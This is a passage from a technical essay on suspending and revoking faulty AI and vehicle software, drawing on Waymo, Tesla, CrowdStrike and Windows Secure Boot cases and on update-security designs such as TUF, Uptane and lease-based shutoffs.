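Waymo then went further and suspended all service in several cities. It had already stopped in San Antonio in late April, as Claims Journal's *Waymo Suspends Service in Atlanta as Robotaxis Stumped by Floods* (2026) reports. Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston followed, bringing the total to five, though Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) counts six. The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis keep driving into floods* blames the failure on a software patch, but Waymo's filing describes limits on where and when the cars could drive. A patch to the driving software might have made the cars stop before entering floodwater, regardless of the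 forecast.

Service in Atlanta resumed after about a week. Waymo said that only one car there had needed recovery and that a handful of others had been "temporarily waylaid", according to a later report in AJC (2026).

#### When the fix fails too

Over the same months, Waymo's cars were also driving into freeway construction zones, and Waymo did produce a fix for this second problem. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that seven cars entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, some weeks after similar events in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day. It began installing new software on 16 June, started returning to freeways on 25 June, and had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

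In November three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, and another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo extended the restriction to its other American markets but kept driving on ordinary streets. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that by the end of the month the company had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles over cars entering closed freeway lanes and failing to stay stopped for police hand signals.

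The freeway restriction was the more dependable measure in this case, because a car can identify a freeway from its map more easily than it can detect that a street is about to flood. The June software passed whatever tests Waymo applied before lifting the restriction, but those tests evidently missed some construction zones. An operator that replaces a restriction with a fix should be ready to put the restriction back.

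### Who may act, and on what evidence

Waymo's filings show two levels of authority. A Field Safety Committee met the day after the May incidents and restricted freeway driving. It could act on limited evidence because the restriction was easy to reverse. The company's Safety Board considered the matter on 1 June, asked for more information, and decided on 8 June to conduct a recall. If the restriction had required the Board's decision, the cars would have stayed on freeways for another three weeks.

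O'Brien and colleagues suggest spreading the power to stop still more widely. They base the idea on the Andon cord in Toyota's factories, which any worker on the line can pull to halt production. Amazon similarly lets customer-service staff withdraw a product after complaints of defects. Sharing the power to stop brings more false alarms, but it helps when the only person with authority is asleep or is responsible for the revenue that a suspension would lose. Either way, the response plan should name a deputy for every decision.

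Some decisions must be made faster than a person can make them. If a model is about to print instructions for making a pathogen, the filter has to block the text automatically, because a person who reviews it an hour later cannot take it back. O'Brien and colleagues would automate such cases where the threshold is clear, and keep a manual option for dangers nobody foresaw.

Restarting can require more evidence than stopping. In the paper's example, companies testing Covid vaccines paused trials after a participant fell ill, before anyone knew whether the vaccine had caused the illness. AstraZeneca then needed regulators in five countries to agree before it could continue one of its trials. The authors concede that this process can be cumbersome. California's order similarly lasts until Waymo demonstrates that its corrections are effective.

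Governments also hold some of this authority, and the Fable 5 case was partly about how they should use it. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wants a transparent process set out in statute. Kessler told the committee that more regulation does not necessarily mean more national security, and that companies now know his bureau has tools to limit a model's spread. In practice, an operator has to prepare for an order that arrives late on a Friday and takes effect immediately.

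#### Thresholds

A company can set thresholds in advance, so that a particular finding leads to a particular action. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a model that might help people design biological weapons. If there is evidence that someone has used it to design a dangerous new pathogen, the company calls an emergency meeting. Only customers with safety-critical needs keep the model, and everyone else goes back to the previous generation until the company has dealt with the problem.

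Anthropic has since proposed a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale has four criteria: how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. For the most severe class, such as a jailbreak already in use against power grids, Anthropic would begin deploying preliminary measures as soon as it had confirmed the severity. Anthropic based its argument in June on the first criterion, so a government might want to weight that one differently. But if both sides had agreed on a scale beforehand, they could at least have argued about how the jailbreak should be rated on it.

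The choice of signal matters as much as the level. Waymo reasonably used weather alerts to trigger its limits, but then a street flooded before the alert came. OpenAI's testers felt uneasy in time, but the company had no rule for how to act on their unease. It has since committed to blocking a release based on such impressions, even when quantitative results look good.

Fallbacks also need to be arranged beforehand. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that contracts allow the developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and that they require customers in safety-critical work to have a substitute ready, which could be an older model, ordinary software or human staff. A hospital that has kept its old letter templates can suspend the model with much less disruption than one that has deleted them.

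### Weighing the loss of a service

Early suspensions caused little disruption because few people had built anything on the systems. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will hesitate more as models become embedded in other products, where a sudden shutdown can break customers' applications and, in some industries, cause deaths. The company may also lose customers to a less careful competitor.

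Fable 5 had also been out for only three days, though Anthropic described it as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Opus 4.8 was still available, so for many tasks users lost only the difference in value between the two models. Likewise, withdrawing Fable 5 prevents little harm if an attacker can do the same damage with Opus 4.8.

For robotaxis the substitute is usually a car with a human driver. In May, Waymo was providing over half a million trips a week and, by its own data, was 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). If that figure is even roughly right, suspending the whole service would have put some pedestrians at greater risk. But the average doesn't show how the cars behave at a flooded road or a closed freeway lane, where most human drivers might do better.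 This favours taking the cars off the roads where they do worse than people and leaving them on the others, provided the operator can tell which roads those are. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* notes that losing the freeways could change the routes, length and cost of passengers' trips.

The balance also changes over time. Law professor Bryant Walker Smith told Transport Topics that a pause was the right short-term response to the floods, but that in the long term a robotaxi service has to work in bad weather because the rest of the world does.

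The hospital can put rough numbers on its choice. Suppose the model drafts 400 letters a day, 30 of them for children under two, and six of those mention the painkiller. A nurse needs ten extra minutes to write a letter by hand.

| Measure | Extra nursing time per day | Wrong doses still sent per day |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the model on | None | 6 |
| Filter drafts that name the painkiller, but miss one brand name | 50 minutes | 1 |
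| Write all letters for children under two by hand | 5 hours | 0 |
| Suspend the model | 67 hours | 0 |

The filter still lets through one double dose a day. Suspending the model takes 62 more hours of nursing time than writing the under-twos' letters by hand, and prevents no more wrong doses. The under-twos rule works because every patient's record contains a date of birth, which the system can check before the model writes anything. If the hospital finds that some dates are missing or wrong, it should have nurses write those patients' letters too. If the pharmacist later finds that the model also gets doses wrong for older children, the hospital will have to raise the age limit or suspend the model until someone has tested the rest.

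## Removing a version from devices and keeping it off

The hospital can change one rule on its own servers to have nurses write some letters by hand, but the carmaker has to change software in 40,000 cars. Each car must fetch the order, check it, stop version 4.2, load a replacement and restart, and any of these steps can fail. Version 4.2 also has to stay off afterwards, although its signature is still valid and a copy may remain on the car's disk.

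### From the signed order to the running car

Suppose the carmaker decides to go back to version 4.1. The people who hold its signing keys sign a notice that lists 4.1 as the version to install and no longer lists 4.2. Each car fetches the notice, checks the signature, downloads the 4.1 files and compares their hashes with those in the notice. The car now has 4.1 on disk but is still running 4.2.

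Mender's *Edge AI Models*, a guide from a company that sells device update software, describes the remaining steps for a voice assistant on a small on-board computer. The device has one folder for the models in use, one for new models and one for backups. When a new language model arrives, a script checks that the file is at least 100 megabytes, which catches badly truncated downloads. It then copies the current model to the backup folder, stops the programs that use it, swaps the files, restarts the programs and waits for the model server to answer a test request. If something fails, the script puts the old model back.

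Restoring the old model makes sense when an ordinary update fails, but in a revocation the backup is the withdrawn version. If 4.1 failed to start in some cars, a script like this would reinstall 4.2 in them. The carmaker should change the script so that a failure leaves the sign reader switched off, and should delete the backup once 4.1 is working.

The health check needs changing too, because a server can answer a test request while running a faulty model. For the sign reader, the script could run the new version on a few stored pictures of roadworks signs and confirm that it reads them as 30. Mender's printed script also sends up to five requests, two seconds apart, and carries on even if none succeeds, so anyone who copies that part needs to add a line that reports the failure.

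The script has to stop the program as well as replace the file, because **deleting a model's file does not unload the model** from memory. On Linux, which many such devices use, deleting a file that a program has open removes only the file's name from the folder. The data stays on the disk until the program closes the file. An engineer who deletes 4.2 will no longer see it in the folder, but the car will keep reading signs with 4.2 until someone restarts it. If the program crashes before then, it will have no model to load when it restarts, and the sign reader may fail in the middle of a journey.

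Update systems usually download the replacement before stopping the old version, to keep the interruption short. When the old version is dangerous, the carmaker can instead send a short command that switches off the speed-limit display at once, then replace the model when the car is next parked.

Finally, the car reports the result. Mender's example reads the model's name from a configuration file. That file shows which model the device should load, but not which one is in memory, so the carmaker needs other evidence of what is running.

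### The Update Framework

Someone who controls the connection between a car and the carmaker can interfere with a revocation without forging a signature. In a **rollback attack**, the attacker sends the car an old notice that lists 4.2. The carmaker signed that notice, so the signature is valid. In a **freeze attack**, the attacker keeps sending the notice that the car already has, so the car never receives a newer one.

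The Update Framework (TUF) is an open specification for update systems that resist both attacks. Work on it began in 2009, after researchers found security flaws in all the popular programs for installing Linux software. TUF divides signing among four roles. Each role has its own keys and a threshold, which is the number of keys that must sign before a device accepts the result.

| Role | What it signs | Where its keys are | What the device checks |
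|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys that each role may use | Offline | The new list's number is exactly one higher than the last, and enough of both the old and the new root keys signed it |
| Targets | The names, sizes and hashes of the files that devices may install | Offline | The downloaded file matches its entry |
| Snapshot | The current version number of every targets list | Offline | No number has fallen and no list has disappeared |
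| Timestamp | The version number and hash of the current snapshot | Online, because a program signs it again at short intervals | The number has not fallen and the statement has not expired |

Suppose the carmaker's current targets list, number 57, allows version 4.2. To revoke 4.2, the carmaker signs list 58, which contains 4.1 instead. It then signs a snapshot that gives 58 as the current number, and a timestamp that contains the hash of that snapshot. The car first updates its root list, then downloads the timestamp, the snapshot and the targets list in turn, and stores each one that passes its checks.

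If an attacker later sends list 57, the car refuses it because the snapshot requires 58. The car also refuses the whole old set, including the old timestamp and snapshot, because the old timestamp has a lower number than the one it has stored. These comparisons protect only cars that have already received list 58. An attacker can still freeze other cars at list 57 by sending them the old set, because it matches everything they have stored.

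The expiry date on the timestamp limits how long a freeze can last. Suppose the carmaker signs a new timestamp every day and makes each one valid for two days. The attacker can replay the last one for two days at most, after which the car rejects it and reports a possible freeze attack. The Update Framework's *Security* states the general principle that trust should expire unless someone renews it. An attacker who controls the connection can still block the revocation, but can no longer make the car appear up to date. TUF leaves the response to the operator, which might let the sign reader keep running or switch it off until a fresh notice arrives.

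This check depends on the car's clock. If the clock is a month behind, the car will accept a notice that expired three weeks ago. *Best Practices* for Uptane, a version of TUF designed for vehicles, therefore requires a car's control unit to receive a fairly recent time as soon as it has power.

An attacker who steals the timestamp key can prolong a freeze until the snapshot expires, but cannot make a car install a file that the targets role has not approved. The carmaker can then use the root keys to sign a new root list that omits the stolen key. A car that has been off for a year downloads every root list it missed, one at a time, and checks that each is signed with enough keys from the list before it.

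Rising version numbers also create a weakness. An attacker with stolen keys could raise the numbers so far that every later genuine notice would look like a rollback. Under TUF, the device therefore deletes its stored timestamp and snapshot metadata after the root role replaces the keys for either one.

Not everyone thinks the constant signing is worthwhile. *Why does it need to be so TUF?*, a post by a developer at the open-source signing project Sigstore, calls it "by far the most controversial part of TUF" because it deals with a narrow threat. A signing server that fails for a long weekend can also stop the whole fleet from accepting updates, including revocations. But the expiry date also exposes freezes that no attacker caused, such as when a badly configured cache keeps serving last month's notice. For software that can injure people, the extra work seems justified.

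TUF gets the right lists and files to the device and leaves installation to the operator's own software. After the carmaker removes 4.2 from the targets list, cars will not download it again, but nothing in TUF makes a car delete or stop running the copy it already has.

### Uptane, the version for cars

A car contains many small computers, called electronic control units, and two cars of the same model may need different software. *Secure OTA Updates for Vehicles with Uptane* (2017) describes how earlier systems made carmakers choose between selecting updates for individual cars on demand, which requires signing keys on a connected server, and keeping the keys offline to limit the damage from a break-in. According to the presentation, one drawback was that an operator could not instantly block only the faulty updates.

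Uptane avoids the choice by keeping signed information in two separate repositories. The Image repository, which uses offline keys, describes every update for every unit in every vehicle. The Director repository, which uses online keys, selects the software for a particular car. Both repositories use the TUF roles. In the arrangement that Visalom, Antoci and Andronescu describe, one unit, the primary, contacts both repositories and a time server on behalf of the other units. The primary accepts a file only if both repositories list it.

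The carmaker can therefore revoke 4.2 quickly by having the Director assign 4.1 to every affected car, which needs only the online keys. But the Image repository still lists 4.2 as genuine, so someone who broke into the Director could assign it again. To prevent that, the carmaker also has to gather the holders of the offline keys to sign a new list without 4.2. The response plan should include both steps, because an operator that sees the first one work may forget the second.

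Some units have too little memory or processing power to check both lists, so they check only the Director's and rely on the primary unit to check the other. Every unit also signs a report of what it has installed and any attack it detected. From these reports, the carmaker can list the software on each unit as well as in each car.

### Counters, deny lists and revoked keys

TUF and Uptane protect a car's software downloads. But a mechanic could still install 4.2 by fitting a replacement computer that contains it, or someone could copy the files over a cable. To keep the old version off, the car also has to check its software before loading it each time it starts.

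| Method | What the car stores | What it blocks | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-rollback counter | The lowest version number that may run | Every version below that number | It blocks good old versions along with bad ones |
| Deny list | The hashes of particular files, such as 4.2 | Only those files | It misses any faulty version that nobody listed |
| Key revocation | A key that the car no longer trusts | Everything signed with that key | It blocks good files too, until someone signs them again with another key |

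A deny list of hashes works better here than in the search for the hospital's models. An attacker can give version 4.2 a new hash by changing one byte, but that breaks the signature, and the car refuses any file without a valid signature. Listing every bad version is difficult because they may span years of releases.

**Going back to 4.1 conflicts with an anti-rollback counter.** The counter must stay low enough for 4.1 to run, so it also lets 4.2 run. A program that compares version numbers will also treat 4.2 as an upgrade, because its number is higher. The carmaker can avoid both problems by republishing the old 4.1 model as version 4.3 and then raising the counter to 4.3, which blocks 4.2 and everything before it. TUF's list numbers allow the same approach, since list 58 is newer than list 57 even though it contains older software.

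The carmaker should raise the counter only after 4.3 has started and passed its health check. If the carmaker raises it earlier and 4.3 will not run, the car has no version it is allowed to start, and nobody can lower the counter.

### Why Windows still trusts old boot software

Microsoft has been trying since May 2023 to keep old versions of the boot manager, the signed program that starts Windows, off PCs. Secure Boot, a firmware feature, lets a boot manager run only if the firmware trusts its signature. The BlackLotus malware gets past Secure Boot with a rollback attack. Writing for Microsoft, Ogbuanya (2024) explains in *Revoking vulnerable Windows boot managers* that the malware installs an old boot manager with a known flaw and a valid signature. The firmware's deny list did not include the old versions that BlackLotus used.

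Microsoft first blocked some vulnerable boot managers by version number and put others on the deny list, but it then found several ways to bypass these blocks. In April 2024 it offered a way to deny the 2011 certificate behind the signatures on all its existing boot managers. (A certificate is a signed file that confirms who owns a key.) Denying the certificate blocks every old boot manager at once, so nobody has to find and list them all.

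Microsoft's *How to manage the Windows Boot Manager revocations for Secure Boot changes* (2023) describes the four steps in the change and identifies the weakness as CVE-2023-24932.

1. Add a new certificate, issued in 2023, to those the firmware trusts.
2. Install a boot manager signed under the new certificate.
3. Put the 2011 certificate on the deny list.
4. Raise an anti-rollback counter in the firmware.

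From then on, a new boot manager compares its own number with the counter and stops if its number is lower. Boot managers that predate this feature lack the check, so the PC also needs the deny list to block them.

Windows enforces the order of the steps because a PC that denied the old certificate before it trusted the new one would have no boot manager it could run. Ogbuanya warns administrators not to bypass this safeguard by making the change manually.

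#### How a correct revocation can stop a PC

Even when its steps are done in the right order, the revocation can stop machines from starting. Old recovery drives and installation disks no longer work, because they contain boot managers signed under the 2011 certificate. Some virtual machines running on VMware's software fail to start. Microsoft has blocked the change on certain HP computers until their owners update the firmware, and on computers with Qualcomm chips because of firmware faults.

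When an office starts its PCs over the network, the server cannot switch to the new boot files until every PC it serves trusts the new certificate. Until then, any PC that rejects the old certificate can't start from that server. A single PC that does not yet trust the new certificate can therefore delay the revocation for the whole office.

Reformatting the disk does not undo the revocation, because the deny list is in the firmware. If a PC will not start, the owner has to turn off Secure Boot and reset its keys to the factory settings. That gets the PC running but leaves it vulnerable to BlackLotus again until the owner reapplies the revocation.

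#### The position in 2026

In late August 2026, Microsoft still had no date for making the revocation automatic. It has promised at least six months' notice, so if it keeps that promise, automatic enforcement cannot begin before late February 2027. Until enforcement begins, the owner or administrator of each PC decides whether to revoke the old certificate.

The 2011 certificate expired on 19 October, according to Fakti.bg's *Windows is moving to a new version of Secure Boot*, but expiry did not revoke it. PCs with the old certificate still start as before, though Help Net Security's *Microsoft begins Secure Boot certificate update for Windows devices* (2026) reports that PCs without the new certificates stop receiving new protections for the start-up process. An attacker can still use a boot manager signed years ago on any PC that has not blocked the old certificate.

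An administrator asked in March whether there would be a central setting for revoking the 2011 certificates. Microsoft (2026) ruled this out for the whole set because revoking certificates that existing components still need would "completely break Windows". In a follow-up, the company said it does recommend revoking the boot loader's certificate "in the long run".

A device can have the new certificates without having finished the change. *Revoking P16 CA-2011 Breaks Secure Boot Stalemate* (Tittel, 2026) describes one such case, on Tittel's own laptop. He ran Microsoft's update task repeatedly without success. He had to explicitly request the revocation before his checking tool reported that the old certificate was blocked and the new boot manager was in use.

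Microsoft's cautious delay is easier to defend than the same delay would be for a driving system. An attacker needs administrator rights or physical access to a PC before installing BlackLotus, whereas a mistaken revocation could disable PCs that nobody has attacked. But the delay has left many machines open to an attack that Microsoft understood in 2023. Organisations can act sooner by testing one PC of each type, as Microsoft advises, and revoking the certificate on the types that pass.

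Operators of AI systems can avoid some of this difficulty by signing each component with its own key. If the carmaker signed the sign reader and the braking software with the same key, revoking that key would block both. The carmaker should also install a second trusted key in every car before it needs one.

### Tesla's weekend revocation

Tesla removed a faulty firmware release from nearly all affected cars within a week in October 2021, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021). The release, 2021.36.5.2 (known to drivers as FSD Beta 10.3), contained an early-access version of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance software.

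Tesla sent out the release late on Saturday 23 October. On Sunday morning, customers began to report false collision warnings and cars braking for no reason. Within hours Tesla had cancelled the release on cars that had not installed it. On cars that had installed it, Tesla disabled the collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, returned the software to the nearest available version, or did both.

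Engineers reproduced the fault by Sunday evening. It occurred when a car woke from a standby mode in which one of two chips had been asleep. The chips could lose communication with each other, which made the neural networks that process video run less consistently and sometimes compute negative speeds for other vehicles. The cause was in the software around the networks, so replacing only the networks might have left the fault in place.

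The engineers wrote a corrected version, 2021.36.5.3, and tested it overnight. Tesla began sending it out on Monday morning, and it turned the warnings and emergency braking back on in each car that installed it. The company formally decided on a recall on Tuesday, when the fix was already reaching customers.

Disabling emergency braking was itself a risk, because some cars could not brake automatically in an emergency for up to a day or so. But drivers could still brake themselves, and a car that brakes suddenly for no reason may be hit from behind. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries from the fault. Its choice looks reasonable for a short period, but would have been harder to justify if the fix had taken a month.

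By Friday 29 October, all but 17 of 11,704 cars had installed the corrected version or a later one. Tesla amended the filing on 22 December. NHTSA's amended report raises the number of cars to 11,728 and adds that Tesla received 39 relevant customer reports and that every car had the fix by 12 November.

The October figure of more than 99.8 per cent was therefore based on a list that omitted 24 cars. If none of those 24 had installed the fix by then, the true figure was 99.65 per cent.

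This fleet was also easy to reach. The drivers had joined an early-access programme, and their cars had received a wireless update a few days before, so few were likely to be disconnected. An operator with millions of older devices should not expect to match Tesla's speed.

### Removing one behaviour

A few months later, Tesla removed a feature that was working as designed. The "rolling stop" let a car pass through an all-way stop junction at up to 5.6 miles per hour without stopping. According to Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality*, it worked only if the driver had enabled it, the car detected no relevant traffic, pedestrians or cyclists near the junction, visibility was sufficient, and every road into the junction had a limit of 30 miles per hour or less.

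Tesla introduced the feature in software version 2020.40.4.10 and disabled it starting with version 2021.44.30.15, which it planned to send out in early February 2022. Returning to the previous release would not have helped, because the feature had been in the software for more than a year. Going back far enough to remove it would also have removed all of Tesla's later improvements.

A behaviour has no hash or version number, so a deny list can block it only by blocking every version that contains it. The operator also has to keep it out of later releases. Tesla said that releases after 2021.44.30.15 would not contain the rolling stop. To ensure this, an operator can add a release test that drives a simulated car up to an all-way stop and rejects any version in which the car does not stop. This test matters more when a neural network has learned the behaviour from examples, because retraining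 on the same examples may bring it back.

### CrowdStrike and the limits of fast withdrawal

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file of detection rules to Windows machines that ran its software. It withdrew the file 78 minutes later, but by then the file had crashed about 8.5 million machines, according to Microsoft's estimate.

Withdrawing the file protected machines that had not yet downloaded it, but did little for the rest. CrowdStrike's software loads early in the start-up process, so an affected machine crashed each time it restarted, usually before it could download the correction. Technicians had to start each machine in a repair mode and delete the file, often in person. If the disk was encrypted, they also needed its recovery key. The number of connected Windows machines took about ten days to return to roughly 99 per cent of its earlier level.

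The rules used 21 input values, but the software on the machines supplied only 20, and CrowdStrike's checking program missed the mismatch. Customers could choose to run an older version of the software, but the rule files still went to everyone at once so that protection against new attacks would arrive quickly.

A deny list is also a small, urgent file that goes to the whole fleet, so a badly formed entry could stop thousands of devices that were working safely. Each device therefore needs a simple recovery program that starts before the AI software and can fetch a new order by itself. The car can then receive the correction even if the sign reader crashes at every start.

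### Canary groups, and when to skip them

**Staged release** means sending an update to a small group of devices first, watching the results, and then sending it to larger groups. Engineers call the first group a canary group. CrowdStrike began releasing its rule files this way after the crash. Microsoft is also adding its new Secure Boot certificates in batches. According to Microsoft (2026), the January 2026 Windows update covered a first batch of devices that the company rates "High Confidence", and February's update added more.

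The early-access drivers in the Tesla case served as a canary group. The release reached fewer than 12,000 cars before the complaints began, but those cars were on public roads, so the fault also put other people at risk.

A rare fault will often not show up in a small group. Suppose a replacement for the sign reader stops one car in 1,000 from restarting. If the faults occur at random, the chance of at least one failure in a group of n cars is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. With 400 cars the chance is 33 per cent, and with 4,000 it is 98 per cent. But faults often affect a particular type of hardware, so the carmaker can improve its chances of finding them by including every type of computer it has fitted.

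Staging also leaves the unsafe version running in every car that is still waiting. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the carmaker is sending. It should send the command that turns off the speed-limit display to all 40,000 cars at once, because the command changes only one setting and the carmaker can practise it beforehand and reverse it afterwards. The replacement model is more complicated and might stop a car's computer from starting, so it should go to a canary group first. With the display already off, the extra days of testing cause drivers some inconvenience but don't expose them to wrong speed limits. Tesla worked in a similar order, disabling features within hours and sending the corrected software after a night of tests.

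A permanent change should almost always go through a canary group first, even when time is short. Raising an anti-rollback counter or denying a certificate can leave a device with no software it is allowed to run, and the operator may be unable to reverse that remotely. The carmaker can end the immediate danger by switching off or replacing version 4.2, then raise the counter a week later.

If a component has no off switch, the operator has to compare the two risks. Suppose 4.2 causes about two dangerous misreadings a day across the fleet, a staged replacement would take a day, and an untested replacement has a one per cent chance of disabling every car. The carmaker would do better to test the replacement for a few hours than to risk disabling all 40,000 cars. If 4.2 instead made hundreds of cars an hour brake hard on motorways, even a few hours would be too long, and the carmaker should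 send the replacement to every car as soon as it had worked on one test car of each type.

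## Devices that are offline when the order goes out

Some of the carmaker's 40,000 cars will miss the order to replace version 4.2 because they are in underground garages or have flat batteries. The carmaker needs to know how long these cars take to catch up, and must decide what they should do in the meantime.

### Two years of Tesla's Autopilot recall

In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars equipped with Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. Tesla said Autopilot's controls might not do enough to prevent drivers from misusing it, and sent the cars a software update. NHTSA later opened a query into whether the update was adequate, but the figures below cover only how many cars received it. The counts of remedied cars come from NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), and the other columns are calculated from them.

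| Quarter | Cars remedied | Share of all recalled cars | Cars outstanding | Share of outstanding cars fixed since the last report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, first | 1,821,966 | 89.7% | 209,254 | |
| 2024, second | 1,917,593 | 94.4% | 113,627 | 46% |
| 2024, third | 1,982,431 | 97.6% | 48,789 | 57% |
| 2024, fourth | 1,993,517 | 98.1% | 37,703 | 23% |
| 2025, first | 1,998,849 | 98.4% | 32,371 | 14% |
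| 2025, second | 2,002,587 | 98.6% | 28,633 | 12% |
| 2025, third | 2,005,634 | 98.7% | 25,586 | 11% |
| 2025, fourth | 2,007,492 | 98.8% | 23,728 | 7% |

Smith's forecast that wireless recalls would approach 100 per cent completion looks accurate here. But the remaining 1.17 per cent is 23,728 cars, and Tesla is reaching them more and more slowly.

If Tesla had gone on fixing 46 per cent of the outstanding cars every quarter, as the first two reports suggested, about 2,900 would have been left at the end of 2025. The actual number was eight times as high. A forecast based on the third report's rate of 57 per cent would have been even further off, at about 700 cars. At the latest rate of 7 per cent a quarter, halving the number of unfixed cars would take more than two years.

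The share of waiting cars that update each quarter probably falls because some cars connect less often than others. Suppose 1,000 cars are waiting for an update. People drive 900 of them regularly, and each quarter half of the regularly driven cars still waiting install the update. The other 100 are in barns and never connect. In the first quarter 450 cars update, or 45 per cent of those waiting. By the start of the sixth quarter only 28 of the regularly driven cars are still waiting, so about 14 cars out of 128 update that quarter, or 11 per cent. Each regularly driven car is as likely to update as before, but most of the cars still waiting are now the ones in barns.

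This explanation doesn't account for the rise to 57 per cent in the third quarter of 2024, because a fixed mixture of quick and slow cars can only produce a falling rate. Tesla may have been releasing the update in stages. Government Fleet, a trade magazine, reported that the first version would go to "certain affected vehicles" from about 12 December 2023, so some cars in the early backlog may have been waiting for Tesla to offer them the update. If so, the early rate is an even worse guide to how quickly disconnected cars catch up.

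#### What the remaining cars might be

Tesla does not explain in the filing why 23,728 cars are still unrepaired. The "unreachable" column counts letters to owners that could not be delivered, not cars out of contact. Another column counts vehicles that have been scrapped, stolen or exported. Tesla entered zero in both columns in all eight reports. In a recall of two million cars, at least one unrepaired car was very likely scrapped, stolen or exported over two years, so Tesla probably doesn't track these cases or doesn't report them here.

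Toyota does report these counts, and for its recall of 16,679 vehicles over engine software, NHTSA's *Recall Annual Report 23V041* (2026) lists 181 as removed (scrapped, stolen or exported) and 17 as unreachable. If the same share of Tesla's recalled cars had been removed before getting the update, that would be about 22,000 cars, nearly all of the 23,728 that remain. One small recall by another company is weak evidence about Tesla's cars. Still, the 23,728 could be mostly wrecks or mostly cars in daily use, and the difference would matter to a safety regulator.

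Other Tesla recalls have similarly left some cars outstanding. In recall 24V554, 20,018 of 1,849,638 cars (1.08 per cent) were still outstanding after five quarters (NHTSA, 2026). Recall 25V092 was already 99.8 per cent complete in its first report, but 528 of its 376,241 cars were still outstanding nine months later (NHTSA, 2026).

The number of outstanding devices can also fall almost to zero. NHTSA's *Recall Annual Report 22V843* (2026) covers 29,348 Teslas with an airbag fault. After eight quarters, 81 were outstanding, and a year later three were. A company can telephone every owner when 81 cars are left, but not easily when 23,728 are.

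That airbag recall also indicates when to expect more figures on Autopilot. Under the federal statute, as reproduced by FindLaw (2024), a manufacturer files eight quarterly reports and then one a year for three years. The eighth quarterly report on Autopilot came in January 2026, so the next figures should appear in early 2027.

### Running until told to stop, or only on a lease

The carmaker can't send anything to a car that is out of contact, so it has to decide before the car leaves the factory how the car will behave when offline. It can choose between two basic designs.

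In the first design, the car runs the sign reader until it receives an order to stop. If the car can't reach the carmaker, the sign reader keeps running, so the design **fails open**. Owners in remote areas never lose the feature because they have no signal, but a car that stays out of contact can run version 4.2 for years.

In the second, the car runs the sign reader only while it holds a valid **lease**, a signed permission with an expiry time. The carmaker renews the lease whenever the car makes contact. If the lease expires, the sign reader stops, so the design **fails closed**. To revoke version 4.2, the carmaker stops renewing its leases, so even an offline car will stop using that version when its lease expires.

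#### A lease of 72 hours

Suppose each lease lasts 72 hours and the car renews it every 24 hours. If the car renews at noon on Monday, it may run the sign reader until noon on Thursday. Renewing again at noon on Tuesday extends that to noon on Friday.

A car that loses its signal stops using the sign reader between 48 and 72 hours later. If the signal drops just after Monday's renewal, the lease has 72 hours left and ends at noon on Thursday. If it drops just before Tuesday's renewal, the same lease has only 48 hours left.

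In the earlier example, the carmaker sent its order on a Monday morning, when 1,500 cars were out of coverage. With these leases, all 1,500 would have stopped running version 4.2 by Thursday morning, including any that never connected again. The carmaker should still send an explicit order to the cars it can reach, because a car that was only refused a renewal could go on misreading signs for another two or three days.

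If the carmaker's own renewal service breaks down, the same rule makes cars stop using the sign reader even though nothing is wrong with the software. No car can renew, so the first cars stop using it after 48 hours and the last after 72. If renewals are spread evenly over the day, about 1,670 of the 40,000 cars lose the sign reader every hour in between, and half the fleet has lost it by hour 60.

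For a lease of length *L* that devices renew at intervals of *R*, with *R* shorter than *L*:

- a device that loses contact stops between *L* − *R* and *L* later;
- the renewal service can be down for *L* − *R* before healthy devices start to stop;
- a fleet of *N* devices makes *N* ÷ *R* renewal requests per unit of time.

| Lease | Renewed every | A device out of contact stops after | Outage before healthy devices stop | Requests per hour from 40,000 cars |
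|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | 24 hours | 48 to 72 hours | 48 hours | 1,670 |
| 72 hours | 6 hours | 66 to 72 hours | 66 hours | 6,670 |
| 24 hours | 8 hours | 16 to 24 hours | 16 hours | 5,000 |
| 1 hour | 20 minutes | 40 to 60 minutes | 40 minutes | 120,000 |

Renewing the lease more often gives the carmaker longer to repair an outage without letting a withdrawn version run any longer, but it increases server load and mobile data use. The tolerable outage is still always shorter than the lease. A carmaker that wants to tolerate a three-day outage of its own service therefore has to accept that a disconnected car may run a dangerous version for more than three days.

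The formulas assume that contact fails without warning and that every renewal attempt succeeds while contact lasts. A car should retry soon after a failed attempt, because if it waits a full day each time, two failures in a row use up most of the lease.

#### The clock

A lease depends on the device knowing the time. If the clock can be slow by up to *e*, a device may run for *L* + *e* after its last renewal. If the clock can be fast by *e*, some healthy devices may stop after an outage of only *L* − *R* − *e*. Neither effect matters for a clock that drifts a few seconds a day. The main danger is that a device loses power and restarts with a date several years in the past, because every old lease will then look valid.

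The device can store the latest time it has received from the operator and refuse to accept an earlier one. That prevents the clock from going back years, but the stored time may be weeks old if the device has been switched off. A device without a battery-backed clock should therefore fetch a fresh lease each time it starts. Some devices instead measure the time since the last renewal, which works only if the timer keeps running while the device is off. Otherwise a car could sit in a garage for a month and still have two days left on its lease. An owner could also set the clock back deliberately, but that is a form of tampering and belongs with the other kinds.

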